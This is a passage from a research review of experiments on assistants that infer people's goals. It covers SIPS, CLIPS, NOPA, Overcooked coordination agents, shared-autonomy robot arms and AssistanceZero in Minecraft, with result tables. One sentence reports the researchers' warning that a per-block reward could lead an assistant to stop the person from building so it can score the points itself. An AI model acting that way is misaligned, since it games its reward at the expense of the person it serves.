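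Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a larger test in four small planning domains. Some of the test paths were the shortest possible, and the rest came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. The main baseline used the Boltzmann model. A second version of it had advance access to the positions the test paths would visit, which no real assistant could have. The table shows how often each program's top guess was right after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

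| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Boltzmann baseline | Boltzmann baseline that knew the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words (spelling with blocks) | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (attacks on servers) | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

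The baseline's 33% and 5% are what random guessing would score with 3 and 20 goals. These domains have so many possible states that the baseline never finished computing its values. It did finish in Taxi, which has only 125 states, and there it beat SIPS. The table is therefore better evidence that SIPS needs little computation than that it draws better conclusions from the same observations. Results from the shortest-path method support this reading. When the simulated agents made no mistakes, that method named the right goal in every problem by the three-quarter mark, while SIPS scored between 67% and 100% depending on the domain. However, the shortest-path method took up to 30 times as long as SIPS, and it fails when an agent's mistake can't be undone.

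Even SIPS was slow for live help, taking 28 seconds per step with 20 goals on an ordinary 2020 computer. It makes ten guesses per goal, so the computation it needs grows with the number of goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then tested SIPS on five real people, who each produced 30 paths. It named their goals correctly 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in the spelling game, compared with 73% and 87% for simulated people who matched its assumptions. SIPS was therefore no less accurate with real people in the gem puzzle but 14 percentage points less accurate in the spelling game, though five people are too few to say why. Its accuracy fell to 53% in the gem puzzle and 70% in the spelling game with simulated people who considered only about 8 positions at a time, rather than the 38 that SIPS was set up for.

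A second way to check a human model is to compare its interpretations of mistakes with those of onlookers. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the planning model to include slips in single actions and temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "paer" when trying to spell "pear". People watched animations of figures making such mistakes and, at pauses, judged which goals seemed most likely. The extended model's probabilities correlated with people's average answers at 0.87 in the gem puzzle (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling game (27 people), where 1 would be perfect agreement. After "paer", both people's answers and the extended model's probabilities favoured "pear", whereas the Boltzmann model's probabilities favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

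The more detailed model didn't always fit best. In the gem puzzle, models that included only random slips did slightly better when a slip was the figure's only mistake. In the spelling game, the Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the figures undid them within a move or two. The researchers designed the animations to contain exactly the kinds of mistake that the full model covers. They also tuned every model to the human answers, although the full model did well across most settings. A larger limitation is that the study compares the model with onlookers, who can all be wrong about the person acting, while an assistant has to be right about that person.

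### How much goal inference adds to the help

Identifying a person's goal is useful to an assistant only if it changes what the assistant does. Shen and colleagues, who presented their helper at the 2026 ICAPS conference on automated planning, tested identifying the goal separately from acting on it. They generated 500 puzzles with rooms, keys and doors, and with two to six possible goals. The simulated person always took the best route and replanned whenever a door opened. The helper could walk through walls. They compared their helper, which keeps updating its belief about the goal, with four others. The table gives the average number of steps the person needed.

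| Helper | Person never errs | Half of the person's moves are random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 143.8 |
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 50.4 | 104.8 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 44.4 | 78.3 |
| Commits to a goal after six observed actions | 44.6 | 93.1 |
| Commits to a goal once its belief passes a threshold | 42.5 | 87.1 |
| Updates its belief throughout | 40.8 | 76.2 |

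The third helper in the table learns nothing about the person, but it saved 10.1 steps, about three quarters of the 13.7 that the best helper saved. It works out which keys and doors would help on average across all the goals, and in a building with a central hallway, some doors help with several goals. It saved 92% as many steps as the best helper when there were two possible goals, and 64% to 71% as many when there were three to six. A designer who sees only that the best helper saves a quarter of the person's steps could easily think the benefit comes from goal inference, when most of it comes from good planning.

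Goal inference was harmful when the assistant committed too early. Both committing helpers kept their first choice for the rest of the episode, and they did worse than the helper that inferred nothing when half of the person's moves were random. The threshold for committing was very low, at 0.05 above an equal share of the probability, so a more cautious version might have done better. The helper that kept updating had the best result at every noise level except 40% random moves, where the threshold helper took slightly fewer steps (64.1 compared with 65.4).

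When the person made no mistakes, the best helper saved steps in only 65% of the puzzles. That share fell from 70% with two goals to 55% with six.

### Instructions as evidence

People who want help usually say something. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended SIPS to spoken instructions in a system named Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search, or CLIPS. Suppose a person walks towards a door and says "Can you pass me the red key?" when three red keys are lying around. An assistant that follows the words literally might fetch any of them. CLIPS instead asks which goal would make both the walk and the sentence likely:

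1. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant.
2. It lists the next important actions in that plan, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and forms short commands from them.
3. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express each command in the words the assistant heard.
4. CLIPS multiplies the probability of the words by the probability of the person's movements, and updates its belief in each goal.
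5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, weighted by that belief.

CLIPS uses the language model only to score sentences, never to pick the goal, so it can handle many ways of phrasing a request while a planner tracks what is physically possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the gem puzzle, with four gems, and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant must infer that it should bring three of each. The baselines used only the person's actions, only the person's words, or a literal reading of the words. The table shows each method's average belief in the true goal and the length of the resulting plan relative to that of CLIPS.

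| Method | Gems: belief in true goal | Gems: plan length | Household: belief in true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | none | 1.55 | none | 1.48 |

One hundred people also judged scenes from the gem puzzle. They gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and they were less accurate than CLIPS at choosing the best help. GPT-4V, a multimodal language model from 2023, scored 0.29, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing. It was given one picture of the final scene and no examples, so the result is now of historical interest.

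The size of these gaps depends on how the researchers chose the problems. They varied how much the actions and words revealed, and in the gem puzzle they allowed only one instruction because more would have made the inference trivial. The simulated person could ask for a key but could not say "I want the yellow gem". An assistant has much less to infer when a real person states the goal like this. CLIPS is therefore most useful when people leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in, as with the forks and knives, but the experiment doesn't measure how often people do this.

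CLIPS also gave its help to a simulated person. The 100 human participants watched scenes and never received help. CLIPS stopped updating its belief after the instruction and then acted on that belief, while the simulated person followed a joint plan to the true goal unless the assistant was clearly doing something else. CLIPS can't ask questions when it is unsure, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that its method of running through every goal, plan and command stops working when there are too many of them.

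### Helpers in simulated homes

Watch-And-Help, a 2021 benchmark built on VirtualHome, gave its assistant much more evidence. The assistant first watched a complete recording of a simulated person doing a household task, then helped with the same task in a different apartment. A real person could also control the simulated partner, as *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes. The design separates understanding a task from helping with it, but few people demonstrate a whole task before getting help. When the assistant was unsure of the goal, it could do harm, for example by undoing work the person had finished.

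*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the recording, so in its version, Online Watch-And-Help, the assistant has to infer the goal while the person works. The tasks are setting a table (12 possible goals), filling a dishwasher (315), stocking a fridge (315), preparing a meal (18) and getting snacks (1). The goals within a task differ in which objects the person wants, how many and where. If all 661 goals were equally likely, the entropy would be 9.4 bits, not much more than the 7.8 bits of Fern and colleagues' 226 folders.

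The assistant, NOPA, doesn't check all 661 goals. A neural network compares the state of the apartment with its state at the start and proposes 20 goals. A planner then predicts the person's next 15 steps for each of them, and the assistant drops a goal as soon as the person does something outside its predicted plan. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more. To choose what to do, the assistant scores each possible subgoal, such as a plate on the kitchen table, by

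$$V = p \cdot \max(L_M - L_H,\ 0) - L_H - \text{penalty}$$

where $p$ is the share of the remaining guesses that include the subgoal, $L_M$ is the number of steps the person would take to reach it, and $L_H$ is the number the assistant would take. The penalty discourages the assistant from leaving things out of place. Suppose the person would need 40 steps and the assistant 10. Ignoring the penalty, the subgoal is worth 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 if 90% of the guesses include it, and 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1 if only 30% do, in which case the assistant is better off waiting. If it knows that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it can hand the plates to the person.

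Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two apartments that the network hadn't seen in training. They measured speedup, the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with help, minus one. An assistant that knew the goal reached 1.29, so a task that takes 229 steps alone would take 100 with help. NOPA came closer to this than any other method that had to infer the goal. The other methods included the best one from the original Watch-And-Help, which acts on its single most likely guess, and an assistant that pursued whichever subgoal was most common across randomly chosen goals. NOPA's lead over the single-guess method grew when the network had seen only 300 training examples instead of 6,000 and proposed worse goals, so keeping several guesses helped more when the guesses were worse.

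The simulated person used the simulator's built-in planner, and NOPA used the same planner to predict that person. To check whether this match explained the result, Puig and colleagues recruited ten people to control the main figure in ten of the test tasks, either alone or with one of three assistants, without knowing which. The assistants ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup didn't differ significantly between real and simulated users. This is encouraging, but a comparison based on ten tasks can easily miss a sizeable difference, and the researchers chose the participants' goals.

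Later household experiments each removed a different simplification. In *Smart Help* (2024), the assistant has to infer which of three tasks the simulated person is doing, how high they can reach and how much they can lift. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) has eight longer tasks, some outdoors, in which the simulated people have physical limits such as using a wheelchair. A person who leaves an item on a top shelf may not want it or may be unable to reach it, and the assistant should fetch it only in the second case. *GOMA* (2024), in which the assistant and the person can send each other messages, was tested in 25 simulated scenarios with four types of goal, and then with 12 people.

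*MindZero* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed to plan for every guess. It trains a small multimodal language model to write down several possible goals with a probability for each. The model earns a higher reward when its proposed goals make the person's observed actions likely, so no one has to label the true goal. In the paper's tests, language models without this training inferred goals poorly, and methods that combined them with explicit planning were more accurate but slow and computationally demanding. The trained model was faster and more accurate than the planning methods, and it also helped people in real time. It needs no list of goals, but the tests still used goals in a fixed format, such as joining two coloured blocks or completing a household task from Puig and colleagues' benchmark. In the gridworld, the training also relied on a planner that knew the rules to calculate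 the reward. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) goes further by having a robot arm work out the likely goals from the scene in front of it.

### Goals that change during the task

In all the experiments with a measured result so far, the person keeps one goal until the end. In *ColorGrid* (2025), the goal changes along the way. A leader and a follower move around a 32-by-32 grid, where a tenth of the squares hold blocks in three colours, such as red, green and blue. Both players gain points for blocks of one colour and lose points for the other two. Only the leader knows which colour earns points, and it changes at random about once every 48 steps.

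The follower had no human model. The researchers let it learn by trial and error with Independent Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method in which each player learns from its own rewards. They trained it alongside a simulated leader under three sets of rewards, with these results:

| Points for the right colour | Points for a wrong colour | Belief needed to make collecting worthwhile | What the follower learned to do |
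|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | 20% | Collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 33% | Often collect the right colour |
| +1 | −1 | 50% | Collect nothing |

The third column applies the threshold for costly offers, $c/(b+c)$. A follower that hasn't yet learned to interpret the leader's movements is right one time in three. With the first set of rewards, it gains by collecting everything, so it has little reason to look at the leader. With the last set, it loses by collecting anything, so it stops before it can learn what the movements mean. The gains and losses from random collecting cancel out only with the middle set, where the follower learned to pay some attention to the leader.

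All three trained followers did worse than a simple rule that sends the follower to the nearest block of whichever colour the leader collected last. One observation is enough because there are only three colours and a competent leader nearly always collects the right one. In an office, an assistant rarely sees a single action that reveals the whole goal.

Penalties for early mistakes mattered far more than the changing goal, which doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The score hardly moved when the researchers varied the probability of a goal change from zero to 75% per step. In a version where both players knew the right colour, their joint score rose from −0.7 to 48.8 when the penalty for wrong blocks started at zero and increased gradually. The same approach failed when the follower had to infer the colour, and the follower went back to collecting nothing once the penalty started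 to rise. The researchers ran many variations with few repetitions, often only one, and tested no people, so small differences between the variations mean little. The failure also applies to only one learning method, which started without any account of how people behave.

### What the researchers supplied

Methods can be compared fairly when they receive the same goal list, map and user, and these experiments do identify better methods under those conditions. Combining words with actions beat using either alone, and considering several possible goals usually beat committing to one. It is less certain whether the better methods would still be better under different conditions.

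The ranking of methods in the NOPA study was the same with real users as with simulated ones. In gridworld tests that Elhadad and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, changing the simulated user's behaviour reversed the ranking of two methods. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, a method that assumes optimal behaviour had an F1 score of 0.87 when the simulated user took the shortest path, and a program that had learned to copy demonstrations scored 0.79. When the simulated user added needless turns, the scores were 0.57 and 0.84. The goals and the map were the same both times, so someone who tested with only one kind of simulated user would have chosen the wrong method for the other.

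The last row of the table below describes the conditions a product would face. A reset matters because it undoes the assistant's mistakes, such as opening the wrong door, along with any distrust they caused in the person.

| Experiment | Goals | Rules of the world | User in the main test | Cost of a mistake | Reset after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2020 | List of 3 to 20 | Given exactly | Program, partly using the assumed planning model | None, since it gave no help | Yes |
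| CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024 | List of 4 gems or 6 to 12 household goals | Given exactly | Program following a joint plan | Extra steps | Yes |
| NOPA, Puig and colleagues | 661 in a fixed format | Simulator's own planner and a full view of the home | Program using the same planner | Extra steps and misplaced objects | Yes |
| *ColorGrid* | 3 colours | Learned from up to 80 million practice steps | The same program as in training | Lost points | Yes, but the goal changes within an episode |
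| Elhadad and colleagues | List of 2 to 6 | Same map in training and testing | Program behaving as in the demonstrations | None, since it gave no help | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | List of 2 to 6 | Given exactly | Program using the assumed policy | Extra steps | Yes |
| A product in open-ended deployment | Unlisted, and may change | Partly unknown | People with their own habits | Lost time, money or data | No |

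## Experiments in which a person replaces the simulated partner

Elhadad and colleagues reversed the ranking of two methods just by changing how a simulated user walked, so a method's success with a simulated user is weak evidence that it will succeed with people. Several research groups have tested this directly by replacing the simulated user with a person and keeping the rest of the small domain the same. If the score falls, the person's behaviour is the likely cause, because the map, the rules and the task haven't changed.

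The best-known of these experiments use a cooking game. Both players know from the start that they should serve as much soup as possible, so the AI player doesn't have to infer its partner's goal. If it works badly with people, the cause is its model of how people behave.

### Five kitchens and two kinds of practice

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps, and there are five kitchens:

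- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages has two rooms, and each cook is better placed for a different part of the job.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, where the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.
- Forced Coordination has one cook who can only pass things over a counter and another who can only cook and serve.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round.

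Programs had reached expert level at games such as Go through self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to fail in a cooperative game. In a competitive game, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent relies on its partner to carry out the other half of the best plan, and the person's mistake leaves it with 1 point instead of the 8 it expected.

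They trained one agent by self-play and another in a group of three agents that practised with each other. A third agent practised with a model of how people play:

1. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing together and kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen.
2. They split the recordings into two halves. On each half they trained a neural network to copy what people did in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning.
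3. One network became the agent's practice partner. The researchers kept the other as a stand-in for a person in the tests.
4. In most kitchens, the agent practised with itself first and then more and more with the human model. Agents that started with the human model tended to let it do all the work.

The self-play agent scored very well with a copy of itself but far lower with the stand-in, where it struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself.

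Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. In three kitchens, people scored higher with the agent trained on the human model than with either of the other two agents. In the remaining kitchens, they scored about as high with it as with the better of those two. In some cases, they scored higher with it than pairs of people did. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agent's habits and adjusted to them, which the simulated partner could not do. If so, the simulated test exaggerated both how poorly the self-play agent works with people and how much training on the human model helps.

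### Conventions that no person follows

In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent may learn to go clockwise for a certain part of the job. It loses no points for this habit in training because its partner is a copy that has learned the same thing. People have no such fixed preference, and when a person came the other way, the agent kept walking into them until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and it stood waiting for the person to serve the soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model used both pots, and in Coordination Ring it tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

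The agent trained with the cloned network had less of an advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, because the network predicted people badly there. A planning program was even more sensitive to errors in its human model. It performed well when it had the exact model of its partner, but when it planned with one cloned network and played with the other, the program and its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Both networks came from the same set of recordings, so a fairly small error in the human model was enough to cause this. The researchers had also removed all randomness from both players to make planning feasible, which made loops harder to escape.

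### Practising with many partners

Recording people is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents separately so that they would settle on different conventions. They saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. The saved versions no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

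In the main test, 114 people played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of partners. They delivered significantly more soup with the new agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model trained to imitate human players. They also preferred the new agent to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

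The untrained and half-trained partners mattered most. Without them, average deliveries per game with a model trained to imitate human play fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and scores with real people also fell significantly. People in the study stood still much of the time, which partners rarely do in self-play.

The results also weaken the case for training with human data. Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained with a human model did clearly better than one trained in a population, but their population had only three agents. When Strouse and colleagues used a population of 32, people delivered about as much soup with either kind of agent, though the people still preferred the one trained with the human model.

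### Unfamiliar situations and new kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation, that practising with the cloned human might have helped only because it behaved more randomly than a self-play agent and so led to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found strong support for it in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten self-play agents separately and paired them with each other. They then trained ten more that began each practice game in a situation taken from games between different agents. These agents still practised only with themselves, so they had no opportunity to agree on a convention with each other. The table shows the average scores.

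| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, with another agent | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

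In the last three kitchens, the varied starts removed more than half of the total gap between playing with a copy and playing with another agent. The largest remaining gap is in Coordination Ring, where the direction of travel is a convention that two players can disagree about. Conventions therefore explain part of the failure, but unfamiliar situations seem to explain more.

These scores come from agents playing with agents, but Gessler and colleagues also tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including those trained with a human model. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they had all the skills to make more soup.

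If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, training an agent in many kitchens should help it work with new people as well as in new kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single self-play agent on kitchens randomly generated by a program that can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ of them. People scored higher with this agent than with agents that had trained with many partners in one kitchen, and they rated it above every other agent in the study.

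*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Its agent practised with varied partners in generated kitchens and learned to predict how the kitchen would look one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. Seventy-three people played one short game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. They scored highest with the new agent, even though it had never practised in those kitchens and four of the other five agents had practised in the kitchen where they were tested. Participants also found the new agent more adaptable and less frustrating.

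The new agent's training differed from the others in combining different partners with different kitchens. The variety of the partners' habits doesn't explain this success by itself, because by the researchers' own measure, the new agent's partners were less varied than those of three competing methods. In 100 more generated kitchens, where all the partners were programs, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed, while the new agent did better than one trained by the method of Jha and colleagues.

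These kitchens have new layouts, but the rules and the reward stay the same. The generator takes its walls from the five original kitchens, then moves the onions, plates, pots and serving points and rotates the map. The gains have therefore carried over to new people and to new arrangements of a familiar task, but none of these studies tested the agent's help on a different task.

The studies use different kitchens, game lengths and participants, so it is hard to say how much of the original gap remains. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) found that people scored higher with the study's agent than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045), so an agent can be at least as useful as a skilled person in a kitchen it has practised in. But the 40 people who tested the agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) generally scored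 lower with them than other programs did. The researchers attributed this to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

### Steering a robot arm together

Unlike the cooking agents, an assistant for a robot arm usually has to infer a goal. The person steers with a joystick, and the assistant estimates which object they are heading for and adds its own movements. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) compared two such assistants. The first helps from the start, weighing all the possible goals with the shortcut of Fern and colleagues. If all the objects are ahead, it moves forward before it knows which one the person wants. The second waits until the arm is close to one object and then helps the person reach it.

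Ten people with experience in robotics used both assistants to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with continuous help and moved the joystick less. But they also felt significantly less in control with it, and one of them wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the assistant that waits) to 7 (continuous help), though with ten people this lean toward the assistant that waits was not statistically significant.

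People had the opposite preference in a harder task. Javdani and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, asked people to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controls only two directions at a time. The 22 participants included in the analysis liked continuous help significantly more than the assistant that waits. The most tedious part, turning the fork to point downwards, came first, when the waiting assistant was still unsure of the goal. That assistant gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average. With continuous help, people finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds.

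A fully automatic arm was even faster, but it chose the bite for the user. On average, people ranked it below steering the arm without help, though the difference was not significant. One person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Continuous help also had a weakness similar to the problem of the missing gem. When the camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, the correct position was not among the assistant's targets, and the assistant kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. The study used a real assistive arm but tested it only with able-bodied participants, not with people who need one.

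In a third study, people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. One version of the robot kept updating its estimate of which box the person would turn to next. It never collided with anyone, but it was the slowest version because the constant replanning slowed its arm. The job took 65.9 seconds on average, compared with 58.6 for a robot that stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. The fixed-order robot collided with 12 of the 26 people, and those 12 gave it an average rating of 4.4 out of 7. The others gave it 5.6, slightly more than the 5.3 for the robot that kept updating its estimate. Once the researchers took collisions into account, the choice of robot made no significant difference to the ratings.

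A developer who chose by speed alone would have picked the assistant that people tended to disfavor in the first study, the one that ignored which bite they wanted in the second, and the one that bumped into nearly half the participants in the third.

### Users who misunderstand the controls

People can also steer badly because they are wrong about what the controls do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners crash often. Instead of treating their bad moves as random slips, Reddy and colleagues assumed that people choose sensible moves for the physics they imagine. Their assistant works in four steps:

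1. It records people's attempts to land at nine known sites.
2. It looks for settings of the game's physics under which those moves would have made sense.
3. When the player presses a key, it uses these imagined physics to work out where the player expects the spacecraft to go next.
4. It fires whichever thruster comes closest to producing that result under the real physics.

The recovered physics ran more slowly than the real game. Twelve people played 45 games with help and 45 without. With help, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they enjoyed the game rose from 3.9 to 5.9, and their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.8 to 5.3, even though the assistant was replacing their key presses. The users of the robot arm had felt less in control when they got more help. The difference may arise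 because this assistant follows the player's next intended movement, while the arm acts on a guess about the final goal.

Many people seem to share the misunderstanding. The assistant's model for each new participant came from recordings of earlier ones, and Reddy and colleagues got the same result when they later fitted a model to the new participant's own games. But the help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. The study did not test the effect of only slowing the game down, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting the misunderstanding.

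This method needs no list of goals during play, so it avoids the problem of goals missing from the list. Its first step does need known goals, because the researchers found that it was usually too difficult to learn what people believed about the controls without them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would suggest.

### Participants with goals of their own

Except for the people who chose their own bite of food, participants in these studies worked towards a goal that the researchers had set. Strouse and colleagues paid participants 10 cents per dish, and the average bonus of $6.74 exceeded the base payment of $4. Paying per dish is a good way to give all participants the goal of serving soup, but people in open-ended deployment have other goals.

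*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that a person's preferences can matter even in the same small kitchen. A person who dislikes onions may cook only tomato soup, although it takes more moves. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues spoiled this person's soup. It had practised with many partners, but they had all learned to maximise the score and so made onion soup. Such practice prepares an agent for different ways of reaching one goal, so it helps little with a person who has a different goal.

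Some participants in the first Overcooked study got in the agent's way or just watched it, apparently to find out what would make it fail. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from their analysis because the participants behaved this way or the recordings were broken. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage of the human model over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Removing such games makes sense in a test of teamwork, but a released product would have to deal with these users too.

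The sessions were also short. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people spent about five minutes with each agent and about half an hour in the study. Scores can change even within a session. In the Overcooked studies of *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game, although people paired with an AI stayed at the same level.

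## Experiments with very large or unlisted sets of goals

The largest goal set in the household experiments had 661 members, and the cooks in Overcooked shared one goal. Someone who needs help with a program, a document or a room could want any of a vast number of results. Some researchers deal with this by training a network to predict the goal piece by piece. Others let the assistant propose new goals as it works, or do without goals.

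### A house that only the builder can see

Laidlaw and colleagues designed their assistant, AssistanceZero, for a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. A person and an assistant move around in it, placing and breaking blocks. The person sees the house they should build as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Both players gain a point for an action that brings the grid closer to the blueprint and lose a point for a wrong one.

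The houses come from an earlier project whose participants could build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some that were too big and kept separate houses for training and testing, so in every test the assistant helps build a house it has never seen. Some help, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

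### Why trial and error failed

The researchers first tried Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a trial-and-error learning method also used to train the followers in *ColorGrid*. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but built none of the house when it was hidden. A simulated builder placed and broke 200 blocks alone and 203 with the PPO assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the reward signal. The points depend on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, an episode can last 1,500 steps, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so it most easily learns to leave blocks alone. Placing a block gains points on average only if the assistant is more than 50% sure of it, the same threshold at which the *ColorGrid* follower learned to collect nothing.

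The PPO assistant's share of the house rose to 7% when the researchers gave it an extra training signal for choosing the right block type and rewarded it only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by simulating possible moves before it chooses one. To simulate a move, a program has to know how many points the move earns and what the other player will do. An assistant knows neither, so AssistanceZero has a neural network that takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

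- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the points still to come;
- for every position in the grid, a probability for each block type in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person could take next.

A tree search then uses these outputs to choose an action:

1. The program picks an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations, or that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
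2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new grid and estimates the points from the predicted house. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some position, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, and adds the network's estimate of the points still to come.
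5. It uses the total to update its estimates for the earlier actions, then starts again. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in live play, it favours the action it has tried most often.

During training, the program that ran the game knew the blueprint, so AssistanceZero's network could learn from the correct block at every position. PPO had only the points to learn from. With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well in tests without the search, because the network had already learned to choose the actions the search would have found. But a version that could not remember earlier steps contributed nothing.

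### Eight models of a builder

An assistant trained this way needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models of human behaviour.

Two of the models learned to build by maximising the reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three others learned by imitating the recordings, and the last three combined imitation with a tree search. This combined method, called piKL, searches for actions that advance the house but stays close to those the imitating network gives high probability. The table shows five of the comparisons. The prediction error is the cross-entropy on recordings of people building alone, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actions people took.

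| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with search, all recordings | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| The recorded people | – | 25% | 80% |

The reward maximisers built about three times as fast as people at first and predicted people's behaviour badly. Imitation alone predicted it best, but small errors accumulated and it built about half as fast as people. The combined model predicted almost as well as imitation alone and built nearly at people's pace. The four models that learned from only half the recordings predicted slightly worse than their counterparts.

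Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, much like the self-play agents in Overcooked, and those trained with the combined models did best. For the remaining experiments, the researchers used the combined model trained on all the recordings. That model learned about human habits from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before.

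### Simulated builders and real ones

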